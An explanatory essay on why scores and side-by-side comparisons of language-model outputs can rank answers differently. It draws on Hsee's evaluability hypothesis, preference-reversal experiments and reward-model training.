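# Joint and Separate Evaluation: Why Scores and Side-by-Side Comparisons of Model Outputs Can Disagree

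## Scores, comparisons and the two things that differ between them

Joint evaluation means judging two or more options side by side. Separate evaluation means judging one option with no other in view. Psychologists have shown that people sometimes prefer one option when they see it next to a rival, but prefer the rival when they see each on its own. This matters for language models because developers test and train them with both kinds of judgment, asking people or other models to score single answers and to pick the better of two. The scores and the picks often rank the same answers differently.

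*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) gives one such case. The prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question built around the word "peeling". The question had to contain one blank, be 15 to 30 words long, name PersonX and PersonY once each, and have PersonX as its answer. A small language model, Alpaca-7B, wrote two responses. Response 1 described two people peeling an orange together and asked who was better at it, adding in brackets that Person X should count as the expert. Response 2 told a short story in which PersonX peels an orange, PersonY asks for a sip of the juice, and PersonX refuses and then relents. It ended by asking who was peeling the orange and giving the answer.

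Both responses fail the task because neither contains a blank. Three annotators compared them side by side and preferred Response 2 by two votes to one, and one found Response 1 boring in comparison. Other annotators scored the responses one at a time from 1 to 7, giving Response 1 scores of 4, 4 and 5 and Response 2 scores of 2, 1 and 2. They commented that Response 2 broke rules by using too many words, repeating the names and allowing more than one answer. Response 1 also repeats the names, but nobody who scored it mentioned this.

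Format disagreement occurs when scores and comparisons rank the same outputs differently. The peeling pair is a strict reversal, in which one output scores higher but the other wins the comparison. A milder form is the tie mismatch, in which two outputs tie in one format but not in the other. Bansal and colleagues found one form or the other in nearly 60 per cent of the pairs they checked.

### How scores and comparisons are collected

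A score is an absolute rating of one output. In the public dataset documented by *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators in the United States rated answers from 0 to 4 on several attributes, judging each answer independently of the others to the same prompt. This method appealed partly because it could reduce the number of judgments needed. Rating *n* answers to a prompt takes *n* judgments, while comparing every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

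Bansal and colleagues worked with five answers per prompt, so each prompt needed five scores or ten comparisons. They took most of their data from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, paying $150 for 24,600 scores and $600 for 46,500 comparisons. They showed the model each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and recorded a tie if the verdict changed with the order. Their human annotators could declare a tie directly with a button, which they were advised to use sparingly. With scores, a tie occurs when two answers, judged separately, receive the same whole number.

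Comparisons cost more per prompt but remain popular. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of healthcare chatbots, the data workers reported that comparing two answers was quicker and easier than rating one. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) adds that a single score may miss small differences between answers, and that raters disagree about what a good answer is and which number it deserves. It also notes that comparisons can be circular (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) and can change with the set of answers being compared.

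Some comparisons record how strongly the annotator prefers an answer, as well as which one they prefer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes interfaces in which annotators mark their preference on a five-point or eight-point scale running from one answer to the other. Developers then usually discard the gradations and keep only which answer was preferred.

Both kinds of data can train a reward model, which is a model that predicts how good people (or an AI judge) would find an answer. Developers then tune the language model towards answers with high predicted rewards. For scores, Bansal and colleagues rescaled the 1-to-7 ratings to run from 0 to 1 and trained the reward model to match them, penalising the squared error. For comparisons they used the usual method, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model of choice. If *g*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for answer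 *y* to prompt *x*, the probability that *y*<sub>a</sub> beats *y*<sub>b</sub> is

$$P(y_a \text{ beats } y_b) = \sigma\big(g(x,y_a) - g(x,y_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed winner. Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, the method needs no absolute labels, only pairs in the right order.

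For the peeling pair, suppose ratings are rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 1. Response 1, with its rounded average of 4, gets a target of 0.5, and Response 2, with its 2, gets about 0.17. Training on those targets pushes the reward of Response 1 above that of Response 2. Training on the comparison does the opposite, because the loss falls only when the reward of Response 2 rises relative to that of Response 1. The two methods also handle ties differently. Two answers that both score 5 still supply two training targets, but Bansal and colleagues had to drop every comparison marked "equal" because the formula works only when one answer wins.

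According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the standard approach to RLHF treats disagreement among raters as noise around a fixed preference. Psychologists have long had reason to doubt that preferences are fixed. One reason is preference reversal, in which a person's choice between two options changes when only the way of asking changes. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asked what it could mean to say that preferences exist if different procedures rank the options differently.

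### Evaluation mode and response scale

"The way of asking" covers two separate things. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, credit the distinction to Goldstein and Einhorn (1987).

Evaluation mode is whether people judge the options jointly or separately. Response scale is the kind of answer they give, such as a choice, a rating, a price, or a verdict of accept or reject. Hsee and colleagues call this the evaluation scale. Goldstein and Einhorn called the mode the "response method" and the scale the "worth scale", which is easy to get backwards. Combining mode and scale gives four ways to ask about a model's answers.

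| | Graded response | Ungraded response |
|---|---|---|
| One answer in view (separate) | Rate it, say from 1 to 7 | Accept or reject it |
| Two answers in view (joint) | Rate each, say from 1 to 7 | Choose the better one |

All four combinations occur in practice. *HelpSteer* asked for ratings of answers alone. An interface with up and down arrows for an answer comes close to accept or reject. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) showed annotators six responses to an instruction and had them rate each from 1 to 5, which belongs in the bottom left cell. Side-by-side choice is standard in reward-model training.

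When researchers compare "ratings" with "pairwise preferences", they nearly always compare the top left cell with the bottom right, which changes both the mode and the scale. In the peeling example, the annotators who chose Response 2 saw both responses side by side, and they made a choice instead of giving scores. Either difference might have produced the reversal.

Hsee and colleagues describe choice as a special case of joint evaluation, because a choice needs at least two options. They point out that mode and scale are therefore often confounded in ordinary life. A person deciding which of two items to take looks at both, while a person deciding how much to sell an item for usually thinks about that item alone. Hsee and colleagues argue that explaining a reversal between those two decisions requires an account of both mode and scale.

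The table also shows which comparisons change only one thing. In the left column, ratings given alone and ratings given side by side differ only in mode, while in the bottom row, rating two visible answers and choosing between them differ only in scale. Comparing the two cells in the right column is less useful, because "accept" describes one answer and "better" compares two.

Hsee and colleagues cite an experiment by Nowlis and Simonson that compares the cells in the bottom row. Participants saw several products at once, differing in price and brand. Those who had to choose tended towards the cheap, lower-quality ones, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven. Those who had to rate how likely they were to buy each product favoured the expensive ones, such as a $179 Panasonic. Since both groups saw all the products together, the change in response scale was enough to reverse the order. *Expression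 Theory and the measurement of apparently labile values* offers one explanation for such effects. It proposes that people may hold stable preferences but express them differently on different scales, so that someone can choose A over B and still rate B as more attractive.

In a third procedure, Bansal and colleagues showed annotators both responses and had them score each from 1 to 7. The ordering implied by these scores disagreed with the ordering from scores given alone in 58 per cent of 500 pairs, about as often as scores and choices disagreed. The paper does not report how often two identical rounds of separate scoring would have disagreed with each other, so this result does not establish that seeing the responses together rather than alone accounts for nearly all the disagreement between scores and choices.

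### Modes that shade into each other

Rating one option at a time usually still involves some comparison with others. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a house buyer who first looks over all the houses on the market together. If she rejects them all, she then has to say yes or no to each new house as it comes up. Formally that is separate evaluation, but she will think of the houses she saw earlier. Hsee and colleagues therefore treat joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum. Separate evaluation is pure only when each person sees a single option. If the same person judges several options at different times, the later judgments may involve a comparison from memory.

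By that standard, most human scoring of model outputs is partly joint. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, 13 annotators produced 4,000 ratings, an average of about 300 each. By the fiftieth answer, a rater has a fair idea of what the model's good and bad work looks like, even if every screen shows only one response. According to the evaluability hypothesis, the leading account of reversals caused by mode, knowing an attribute's range makes a single value easier to judge. But the rater still can't see the competing answer, and may know that an answer is better than most without knowing that another answer to the same prompt is livelier or more accurate.

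Some projects deliberately make scoring more like joint evaluation. Annotators for *HelpSteer2* (2024), the successor to *HelpSteer*, rated two responses to the same prompt one after the other, because an initial analysis suggested that this gave better calibrated scores. They still gave each response its own rating, but they had just read the first response when they rated the second.

An AI judge that scores each answer in a fresh request carries nothing over from the last one, so its scoring is closer to separate evaluation than a human rater's. The prompt can still supply a standard. Bansal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a prompt that described what a 1 and a 7 meant and included two worked examples, one near the bottom of the scale and one near the top.

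### Mode, scale or noise

People also disagree with themselves and with one another when the question stays the same. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth annotator against the combined judgment of three others. The fourth agreed on 62.7 per cent of comparisons, with half credit when only one side called a tie, and was off by an average of 1.08 points on a seven-point scale when scoring. The peeling pair looks less striking given this variation. The two-point gap between its scores is fairly large, but the comparison was decided by two votes to one, so one changed vote would have removed the reversal.

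Even careful, trained people can judge inconsistently. For *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), 20 graduate-level students judged answers to a sample of questions under rules meant to stop them relying on memory, and they were often inconsistent, especially on the harder questions. AI judges can be inconsistent too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two small OpenAI models gave paired answers nearly the same scores on average, 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale, but still named winners when the prompt forced a choice. Many of those verdicts flipped when the comparison was repeated.

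Older research on gambles shows how to tell noise from a real effect. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, reasons that random error should produce reversals in both directions, so an asymmetry is evidence of a systematic effect. In one of the 1971 experiments by Lichtenstein and Slovic that he reviews, participants chose between a likely small win and an unlikely large one, then put a price on each. They chose the likely win but priced the large one higher in 42.5 per cent of cases and did the opposite in 3.1 per cent, a larger difference than carelessness would produce.

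The test is harder to apply to text. The bets came in two known types, but "Response 1" and "Response 2" are arbitrary labels, so reversals will look balanced across them even if there is a strong effect. An evaluator first has to sort the responses in each pair by some property, such as which follows the instructions more closely and which is more entertaining, and then check whether scores favour one kind and choices the other. The comments on the peeling pair suggest such a pattern, but one pair cannot establish it.

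Ties make it even harder to separate the effects of scale and mode. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 and also compared them in pairs. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although one answer was better by the reference standard. When asked to compare, GPT-5 named a winner in 97.9 per cent of these and was right in 78.5 per cent. The paper attributes the ties to coarse scoring, which is an effect of scale. That may well explain most of the gain, but GPT-5 also saw both answers together when comparing them, so some of the gain could come from the mode.

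A figure for format disagreement, such as the 60 per cent reported by Bansal and colleagues, combines disagreement from at least three sources: the evaluation mode, the response scale, and the noise that would appear if someone asked the same question twice. How much each contributes is still an open question. Answering it requires repeating the same format to measure the noise, comparing ratings given alone with ratings given side by side to isolate the mode, and comparing ratings with choices over the same visible pair to isolate the scale.

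## The evaluability hypothesis, step by step

People can judge some attributes of an option on their own, but can judge others only by comparing them with something else. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, used this difference to explain joint-separate reversals, in which preferences reverse depending on whether people see options together or one at a time. Hsee and colleagues developed the theory three years later. Suppose two options differ on two attributes, one easy to judge alone and the other hard. Someone who sees only one option has to rely on the easy attribute, because she can make little of the hard one. Someone who sees both can also compare them on the hard attribute, so it counts for more in her judgment. If its weight increases enough, the preference reverses.

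Evaluability is how easily a person can tell, without a comparison, whether a value on an attribute is good or bad. Hsee and colleagues assume that the person cares about the attribute, that more of it is always better or always worse, and that she knows which. She may still have no sense of how good a particular value is.

### From a value to an evaluation

Hsee and colleagues illustrate the idea with two business school applicants who differ only in their scores on the GMAT, an admissions test. Applicant A scored 610 and Applicant B scored 590. Anyone who sees both will prefer A, since a higher score is better. When a different judge evaluates each applicant, the result depends on what the judges know about the test. Hsee and colleagues call this knowledge evaluability information. It includes the attribute's neutral value, its best and worst values, how its values are spread, and anything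 else that helps a judge decide how good a value is.

A judge with no such information cannot tell whether 610 is good. Hsee and colleagues assume that these judges will rate any score as neutral on average, so a graph of rating against score is a flat line. Individual ratings may still vary widely around neutral. Adding judges would therefore make the average more precise but no more sensitive to the score.

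The line is seldom quite flat, because people guess from other tests that a score of zero must be bad. But it can be nearly flat. Hsee and colleagues discuss a survey by Desvousges and colleagues about migrating birds that die in uncovered oil ponds. On average, people said they would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Each group saw only one of the numbers, and the respondents did not know how many dead birds is a lot.

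A judge who knows only the neutral value can sort scores into good and bad. If she believes the average applicant scores 500, A and B both look good, about equally so. If she believes the average is 600, A looks good and B looks bad. The graph is a step at the neutral value, so a 20-point gap affects her judgment only if the neutral value falls inside it. People also guess at how much a point matters, so they treat 601 as barely above average and 700 as well above it. This turns the step into an S-shaped curve that is steepest around the neutral value.

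A judge who knows the best and worst scores can place any score between them, and her ratings rise steadily across the range. The slope is shallower when the range is wider. If ratings rose in a straight line from 0 at the worst score to 1 at the best, the 20-point gap between A and B would add 0.2 to the rating on a test that runs from 550 to 650, but only 0.05 on one that runs from 400 to 800. Judges may also treat the midpoint as neutral, which bends the line towards an S. Hsee and colleagues found roughly these three curves (flat, S-shaped and steadily rising) when students rated an applicant's score on an invented exam.

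Range information helps people less when they already know the attribute. Beattie and Baron, cited by Hsee and colleagues, found that varying the range changed ratings only for unfamiliar things.

A prompt can also supply evaluability information. The peeling prompt set a limit of 15 to 30 words, so an annotator who counts 50 words in a response knows it is too long without seeing a second response. Without the limit, she would have to rely on her own sense of how long a quiz question should be.

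### What the judge knows

How easy an attribute is to evaluate depends on the judge. An admissions officer can easily evaluate a GMAT score, but someone who has never heard of the test will find it hard. Hsee and colleagues also distinguish evaluating a value from understanding it. In their example, a traveller learns that a hotel room in a foreign country costs $50 a night. He knows what a dollar is worth, but he can't say whether the room is cheap if he doesn't know the local prices. Similarly, an annotator may understand every word of an answer that lists four causes of a disease and still not know whether the list is thorough.

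Attributes with only two values are often easy to evaluate on their own. An accountant has a licence or lacks one, and a vase is broken or intact, so a judge who sees one value knows whether it is the better of the two. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* notes that in consumer research the easy attribute is often qualitative and the hard one is almost always quantitative.

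Numbers can also be easy to evaluate, though. In one experiment, Hsee had students set salaries for job candidates who differed in their grades and in how many programs they had written in an obscure computer language. Students who had judged a single candidate then rated whether they had any idea how good each figure was, from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea). The average was 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programming experience. These ratings matter to the theory because they measure evaluability separately from the reversal it is meant to explain. Without them, a researcher could call an attribute hard to evaluate simply because it had lost influence in separate evaluation.

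People who lack information about a value often judge the option by its category. Hsee and colleagues take this point from Kahneman and Miller's norm theory and apply it to two public problems, multiple myeloma (a cancer) among the elderly and cyanide fishing in coral reefs. The fishing is serious for an ecological problem, while the cancer is minor for a health problem. People who saw only the fishing gave their problem more importance than people who saw only the cancer gave theirs. People who saw both problems gave the cancer more importance.

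Something similar could happen with two answers to the same prompt, although this is conjecture. An annotator might judge a two-line reply against other short replies and an essay against other essays, and give the reply the higher score. She would notice how much the reply leaves out only when she saw the essay beside it.

### The condition for a reversal

Hsee and colleagues state the theory in words. The algebra below, which is not theirs, simplifies their argument to show when a reversal should occur.

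According to Hsee, people judging one option generally add up the values of its attributes, while people judging two take the difference on each attribute and add up the differences. If value rises linearly with each attribute, both methods rank the options in the same order, so a reversal requires something else to change between separate and joint evaluation. Under the evaluability hypothesis, the influence of the hard-to-evaluate attribute changes.

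The hard attribute is *x* and the easy one is *y*. Option J is better on *x* by an amount *D*<sub>x</sub>, and option S is better on *y* by *D*<sub>y</sub>. The judge gives the attributes weights *w*<sub>x</sub> and *w*<sub>y</sub>, according to how much she cares about each. The easy attribute counts in full in both modes. The hard attribute's contribution is multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, which is *s* in separate evaluation and *j* in joint evaluation, with *s* smaller than *j*.

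In separate evaluation, S comes out ahead when its advantage on the easy attribute outweighs the shrunken advantage of J:

$$w_y D_y > s\, w_x D_x$$

In joint evaluation, J comes out ahead when

$$w_y D_y < j\, w_x D_x$$

A reversal requires both. Dividing each inequality by *w*<sub>x</sub>*D*<sub>x</sub> gives

$$s < \frac{w_y D_y}{w_x D_x} < j$$

The fraction is S's advantage on the easy attribute relative to J's advantage on the hard one. When it lies between *s* and *j*, the hard attribute has too little weight to decide the preference in separate evaluation but enough to decide it in joint evaluation.

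Let J be an accurate but plain answer from a language model, and let S be a well-formatted but less accurate one. Suppose that accuracy is hard to judge from a single answer and formatting is easy to judge. In this invented example, the accuracy gap is 3, the formatting gap is 2, the weights are equal, *s* is 0.3 and *j* is 0.9. The fraction is 2/3, which lies between *s* and *j*. In separate evaluation, accuracy contributes 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and formatting contributes 2, so S wins. In joint evaluation, accuracy contributes 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and formatting still contributes 2, so J wins.

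Changing only the accuracy gap shows how far the reversal extends.

| Accuracy gap | Fraction | Separate: accuracy against formatting | Joint: accuracy against formatting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.6 against 2 | 1.8 against 2 | Formatted answer wins both |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.9 against 2 | 2.7 against 2 | Reversal |
| 7 | 0.29 | 2.1 against 2 | 6.3 against 2 | Accurate answer wins both |

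With these factors, a reversal occurs whenever the accuracy gap is between about 2.2 and 6.7. If the formatted answer contains a gross error, it loses in both modes, and if its error is slight, it wins in both. The reversal can persist even if annotators care twice as much about accuracy as about formatting. For a gap of 3, the fraction then falls to 0.33, which is still above 0.3, so people scoring the answers one at a time still favour the formatted one.

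Because *s* is smaller than *j*, reversals can go in only one direction. When a reversal occurs, the option that is better on the hard attribute wins in joint evaluation and loses in separate evaluation. Hsee makes the same prediction. A test on text would identify which answer in each pair is better on the attribute that people find hard to judge alone. Frequent reversals in the opposite direction would count against the hypothesis.

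The condition also explains why a reversal requires a difference in evaluability. If both attributes are equally hard to evaluate, the same factor shrinks both advantages and cancels out, so the two ratings move closer together but stay in the same order. Hsee found no reversal when students priced televisions using two ratings that were both meaningless to them. Nor should a reversal occur when both attributes are easy to evaluate, since *s* is then almost equal to *j*. Hsee removed a reversal between two CD players by telling students the usual range of sound distortion, which in these terms raised *s*. In the example of the two answers, raising *s* from 0.3 to above 0.67 would also remove the reversal.

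The condition assumes that the easy attribute counts in full in both modes, which is one of several simplifications that limit what it can show. Li and Hsee (2019), in *Beyond preference reversal*, point out that a reversal between two options on two attributes cannot show which attribute's influence changed. The hard attribute may have gained influence in joint evaluation, the easy one may have gained influence in separate evaluation, or both. In the algebra, giving the easy attribute its own factors *e*<sub>s</sub> and *e*<sub>j</sub> changes the limits to *s*/*e*<sub>s</sub> and *j*/*e*<sub>j</sub>, so a reversal is evidence only about those ratios.

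Treating *s* as a constant is another simplification, because the evaluation curves imply that it varies with the two values. A judge who believes that the average GMAT score is 600 will see a clear difference between 590 and 610, so *s* is high, but a judge who believes that the average is 500 will barely notice the difference. An annotator who knows roughly what a passable answer looks like may therefore tell a passable answer from a poor one when scoring each alone, but not a good answer from an excellent one.

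Treating *s* as a multiplier has some support. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* defines the evaluability bias as the tendency to weight an attribute in proportion to how easy it is to evaluate. Mellers, Richards and Birnbaum had found that an adjective affects an impression less when people are uncertain how to evaluate it, and Hsee suggests that people may discount hard-to-evaluate attributes for the same reason. *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions* (2024) argues that people may give little weight to a value they care about very much. So *s* can be low when *w*<sub>x</sub> is high, and annotators who score a fluent, inaccurate answer highly may still sincerely say that accuracy matters most to them.

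### Which qualities of an answer are hard to judge alone

The closest precedent in this literature for judging model answers comes from teaching. In the "Dr. Fox" studies, students gave higher ratings to slick lecturers who said little than to duller ones who covered the material in depth. Hsee and colleagues quote an explanation by Marsh (1984) that resembles their own. Students have heard enough people speak to judge expressiveness and clarity in isolation, but they have no such frame of reference for how much a lecture should cover. Marsh predicted that students who compared a full lecture with a thin one would respond more accurately to the content. This was only a prediction, but an annotator faces the same problem when judging a fluent answer with little in it.

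The following classification extends that reasoning to model answers. It is conjecture, and it would change with the annotator and the prompt.

| Quality of the answer | Judged alone | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to a stated word limit or format | Easy | The prompt supplies the standard |
| Has headings, lists and tidy layout | Easy | The annotator can see it at a glance |
| Is grammatical and polite | Easy | Everyday reading supplies a standard |
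| Covers the subject fully | Hard | Omissions are invisible without a fuller answer |
| Is accurate on an unfamiliar subject | Hard | The annotator may not know the facts |
| Is lively or original | Hard | The annotator may not know what else was possible |
| Is the right length, with no stated limit | Hard | A shorter answer may show that half the words were unnecessary |

The peeling pair fits this table better than it fits the example of the accurate answer and the formatted one. The prompt made its rules easy to check, while a dull question may seem dull only beside a livelier one. If rule-following is easy to evaluate and liveliness is hard, the hypothesis predicts the reversal that occurred. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the interpretation came after the result. The pair does show that the attribute that is harder to evaluate need not be the more important one, since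 the comparison favoured the more entertaining response over the one that annotators thought followed the instructions more closely.

Coverage can also mislead because people find proportions easier to judge than totals. Hsee and colleagues imagine one programme that saves 20 per cent of 50,000 endangered birds, or 10,000, and another that saves 80 per cent of 5,000, or 4,000. They expect people who see only one programme to rate the second higher, because 80 per cent sounds like a lot. Similarly, an answer that gets four of its five points right could score higher than one that gets seven of ten right, when each is rated alone.

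Accuracy fits the theory less neatly than the other hard-to-evaluate qualities. In the experiments that Hsee and colleagues describe, participants see the values in print. A student may not know whether 0.01 per cent distortion is good, but seeing 0.003 per cent beside it shows which CD player sounds better. A model's answer comes with no accuracy figure. An annotator who reads two answers that give different doses of a drug learns that at least one is wrong, but she may not know which. The comparison helps only if it prompts her to look up the dose, or if one answer explains its figure well enough for her to check the reasoning. If she can't check, accuracy may have little effect on her judgement in either joint or separate evaluation, and she may prefer the better-presented answer both times.

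### General evaluability theory

In 2010 *General Evaluability Theory* extended the hypothesis beyond reversals to value sensitivity, meaning whether people react differently to different values of something they care about, such as income, petrol prices or room temperature. Lu and Hsee (2018), in *Joint evaluation versus single evaluation*, summarise the theory as saying that evaluability depends "conjunctively" on the evaluation mode, the judge's knowledge of the attribute, and whether the attribute is inherently evaluable or becomes so only through learning.

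Mode and knowledge can each make a value meaningful, as with the GMAT scores. A judge who sees two scores can rank them without knowing anything else about the test, and a judge who knows the range can rate one score alone. The nature of the attribute can also make a value meaningful. A person can feel that a room is too cold without having learned anything about temperatures, but has to learn which diamonds count as large. An attribute is hard to evaluate when the judge sees only one option, knows little about the attribute and has no inborn reaction to it.

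According to *When Is More Better?*, people are also less sensitive to amounts when they judge by feeling than when they judge by calculation. If so, an annotator who scores an answer from her overall impression should respond less to the number of errors in it than one who counts them.

The hypothesis predicts that whether annotators score answers separately or compare them side by side matters less for experts than for novices. A doctor scoring medical answers one at a time already knows what a correct and complete answer contains, so seeing a second answer adds little, and her scores and side-by-side judgments should mostly agree. A novice scoring one answer at a time should rely on layout, tone and fluency, and should change her mind more often when she sees a fuller answer beside a tidy one.

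The prediction must change when novices can't check the facts. This example uses the accurate answer and the formatted one again, sets the fraction at 0.67, and lets the factors vary with the annotator's knowledge. The figures are again invented.

| Annotator's knowledge of the subject | *s* | *j* | Scored alone | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no means of checking | 0.1 | 0.3 | Formatted answer | Formatted answer |
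| Enough to recognise the better answer on seeing both | 0.3 | 0.9 | Formatted answer | Accurate answer |
| Expert | 0.8 | 0.95 | Accurate answer | Accurate answer |

For accuracy, then, reversals should be most common among people with middling knowledge. Agreement between the two formats would not show that the annotators had judged accuracy well, since the least informed annotators favor the wrong answer in both. Novices can often see differences in coverage when they compare two answers side by side, so for coverage the simpler prediction should hold and novices should reverse most.

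Scoring an answer on its own takes knowledge of what models typically produce as well as knowledge of the subject. A doctor new to annotation may not know how complete a typical model's answer is, so she may struggle to decide between a 4 and a 6. An experienced annotator with no medical training can judge how an answer's length and structure compare with those of other answers, but he can't judge its facts. If evaluability accounts for much of the disagreement between scores and comparisons, that disagreement should shrink as annotators see more answers, and it should shrink much more for qualities such as length and thoroughness than for facts.

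The training annotators need depends on the attribute they are judging. Readers may need little instruction to find an answer tiring to read or insulting, although we can only guess whether such reactions are inborn. If most readers share them, novices who score answers one at a time could agree closely while paying little attention to accuracy. High agreement would then be poor evidence that their scores were sound.

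*General Evaluability Theory* also covers cases in which people mispredict their own or other people's value sensitivity. Someone who writes annotation guidelines can easily make this mistake. She has probably compared several answers to the same prompt while choosing examples, so the difference between a thorough answer and a thin one looks obvious to her. Annotators who score those answers one at a time may not notice it.

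## Laboratory experiments that change only whether options are seen together

Testing the evaluability hypothesis requires showing some people two options together and others one option alone, then asking everyone the same question. Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992) first demonstrated a joint-separate reversal in *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions*, but they also changed the question between the two conditions. They asked participants to imagine a dispute with a neighbour over a vacant lot between their houses. The participant and the neighbour had to divide either the revenue from selling the lot or a tax bill that came with it. Each possible settlement specified an amount for each of them.

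In an experiment by Bazerman and colleagues, one settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500. When participants saw the two together, 75 per cent chose the unequal settlement as more acceptable. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71 per cent gave the equal settlement the higher rating. The researchers concluded that people judging a single outcome care a great deal about how they fare relative to others, while people choosing between outcomes care more about their own payoff.

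Hsee and colleagues attribute the result to evaluability. Someone who sees only one settlement cannot tell how good $600 is, but she notices at once that her neighbour is getting more. Seeing both settlements makes the extra $100 obvious.

The experiment can't show that evaluation mode caused the reversal, because participants made a choice in one condition and gave ratings in the other. Choosing may by itself draw attention to money. Each person must also have rated both settlements, since 71 per cent rated one above the other, so they could compare later settlements with earlier ones from memory. This probably weakened the reversal by making the separate condition more like the joint one.

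A follow-up in 1994 found a similar reversal when MBA students judged hypothetical job offers. Some offers paid well but paid similar colleagues more, and others paid less but treated everyone alike. This result is hard to explain with the evaluability hypothesis, because MBA students know roughly what salaries to expect. Hsee and colleagues answer that seeing a second offer makes a salary even easier to evaluate. That may be true, but the same reasoning would let a theorist call almost any attribute hard to evaluate once a reversal had appeared. Bazerman and others later proposed a different account, in which people want fairness but feel they should take the money.

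### The same question in both modes

Hsee kept the response scale the same by asking everyone for an amount of money. In one study, 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago imagined that they owned a consulting firm and needed a programmer for a computer language called KY. They planned to pay between $20,000 and $40,000 a year. Both candidates had computer science degrees from the students' own university. Candidate J had written 70 KY programs in the past two years and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. Candidate S had written 10 in the same period and had an average of 4.9. One group of students saw both candidates and named a salary for each. Two other groups each saw only one candidate and named a salary for that person.

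| | Candidate J (70 programs, grade 3.0) | Candidate S (10 programs, grade 4.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Seen together | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Seen alone | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Since every answer was a salary, a change of response scale cannot explain the reversal. Candidate J's salary was $6,400 lower when students saw no other candidate, while Candidate S's changed by only $1,500. A grade of 3.0 looked weak to students who used the same grading system every term, and few of them could tell that 70 programs made up for it.

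Candidate S's $5,900 advantage in separate evaluation is far too large to be explained by chance. Candidate J's $2,000 advantage in joint evaluation is less certain, because a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if students valued the candidates equally (*p* = .1).

In another study, Hsee asked 116 students to imagine that they were music majors looking for a dictionary of music in a used book store, with between $10 and $50 to spend. One dictionary had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, while the other had 10,000 entries and looked new. Students who saw both offered clearly more for the larger one. Students who saw only one offered more on average if it was the undamaged one, but this time the doubtful gap was in separate evaluation (again *p* = .1).

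Hsee and colleagues also describe two unpublished studies with the same pattern. In one, people who compared two salary packages slightly preferred the one that paid more in total but declined over four years. People who saw one package at a time favoured the lower-paying one that rose each year. In the other, Lowenthal invented two candidates for Congress. One would create 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanour conviction, and the other would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. Participants voted for the first candidate when they saw both but rated the second more favourably when they saw one at a time. Because the type of response also changed, Lowenthal's study has the same flaw as the experiment on neighbours.

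### Changing what the judge knows

These reversals fit the evaluability hypothesis but could have other explanations. A stronger test is to change how much people know about an attribute and see whether their judgments change as predicted.

Hsee and colleagues first tested the part of the theory about separate evaluation. They asked 294 students to imagine working in a university admissions office and rating a foreign applicant, Jane, on her potential to succeed. Jane had taken the Academic Potential Exam, a fictional exam. They told every student that it measured potential well and that higher scores were better. Each student saw one of four scores and one of three kinds of information about the exam, making twelve groups of about 25. Ratings ran from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good).

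| What students knew about the exam | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 | Rise from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its distribution | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 | 0.71 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 | 2.28 |
| The worst score is 1,100 and the best 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 | 5.26 |

Students who knew nothing about the distribution gave nearly the same rating whatever Jane scored, and none of the differences was reliable. Students who knew the average could distinguish the two scores below it from the two above it, but could not reliably tell 1,300 from 1,400. Students who knew the best and worst scores gave reliably different ratings to all four.

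No student compared two applicants, so this study does not directly test for reversals. It does establish a premise of the hypothesis, that the same difference in value can change separate ratings by less than a point or by more than five, depending on what the judge knows. With partial information, ratings responded unevenly to equal differences. A 100-point step that crossed the average raised the rating by 1.69, while 100-point steps on either side of it raised the rating by 0.15 or 0.44.

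Hsee tested the two parts of the theory together in a study of CD changers, which hold several compact discs. Changer J held 5 discs and had a total harmonic distortion of 0.003 per cent. Changer S held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01 per cent. All 202 students learned that distortion measured sound quality, that less was better, and that CD changers cost between $150 and $300. Half the groups also read that distortion on most models ranged from 0.002 per cent (best) to 0.012 per cent (worst). The students then said how much they would pay.

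| Information about distortion | How students saw the changers | Changer J (5 discs, 0.003%) | Changer S (20 discs, 0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction only | Together | $228 | $204 |
| Direction only | Alone | $212 | $256 |
| Direction and range | Together | $222 | $186 |
| Direction and range | Alone | $222 | $177 |

Without the range, students offered more for J when they saw both changers and more for S when they saw only one. With the range, they offered more for J either way. On that range, J is a tenth of the way from the best value to the worst, and S is four-fifths of the way. Students who saw only S could now tell that it sounded worse than most changers, and the price they offered fell by $79.

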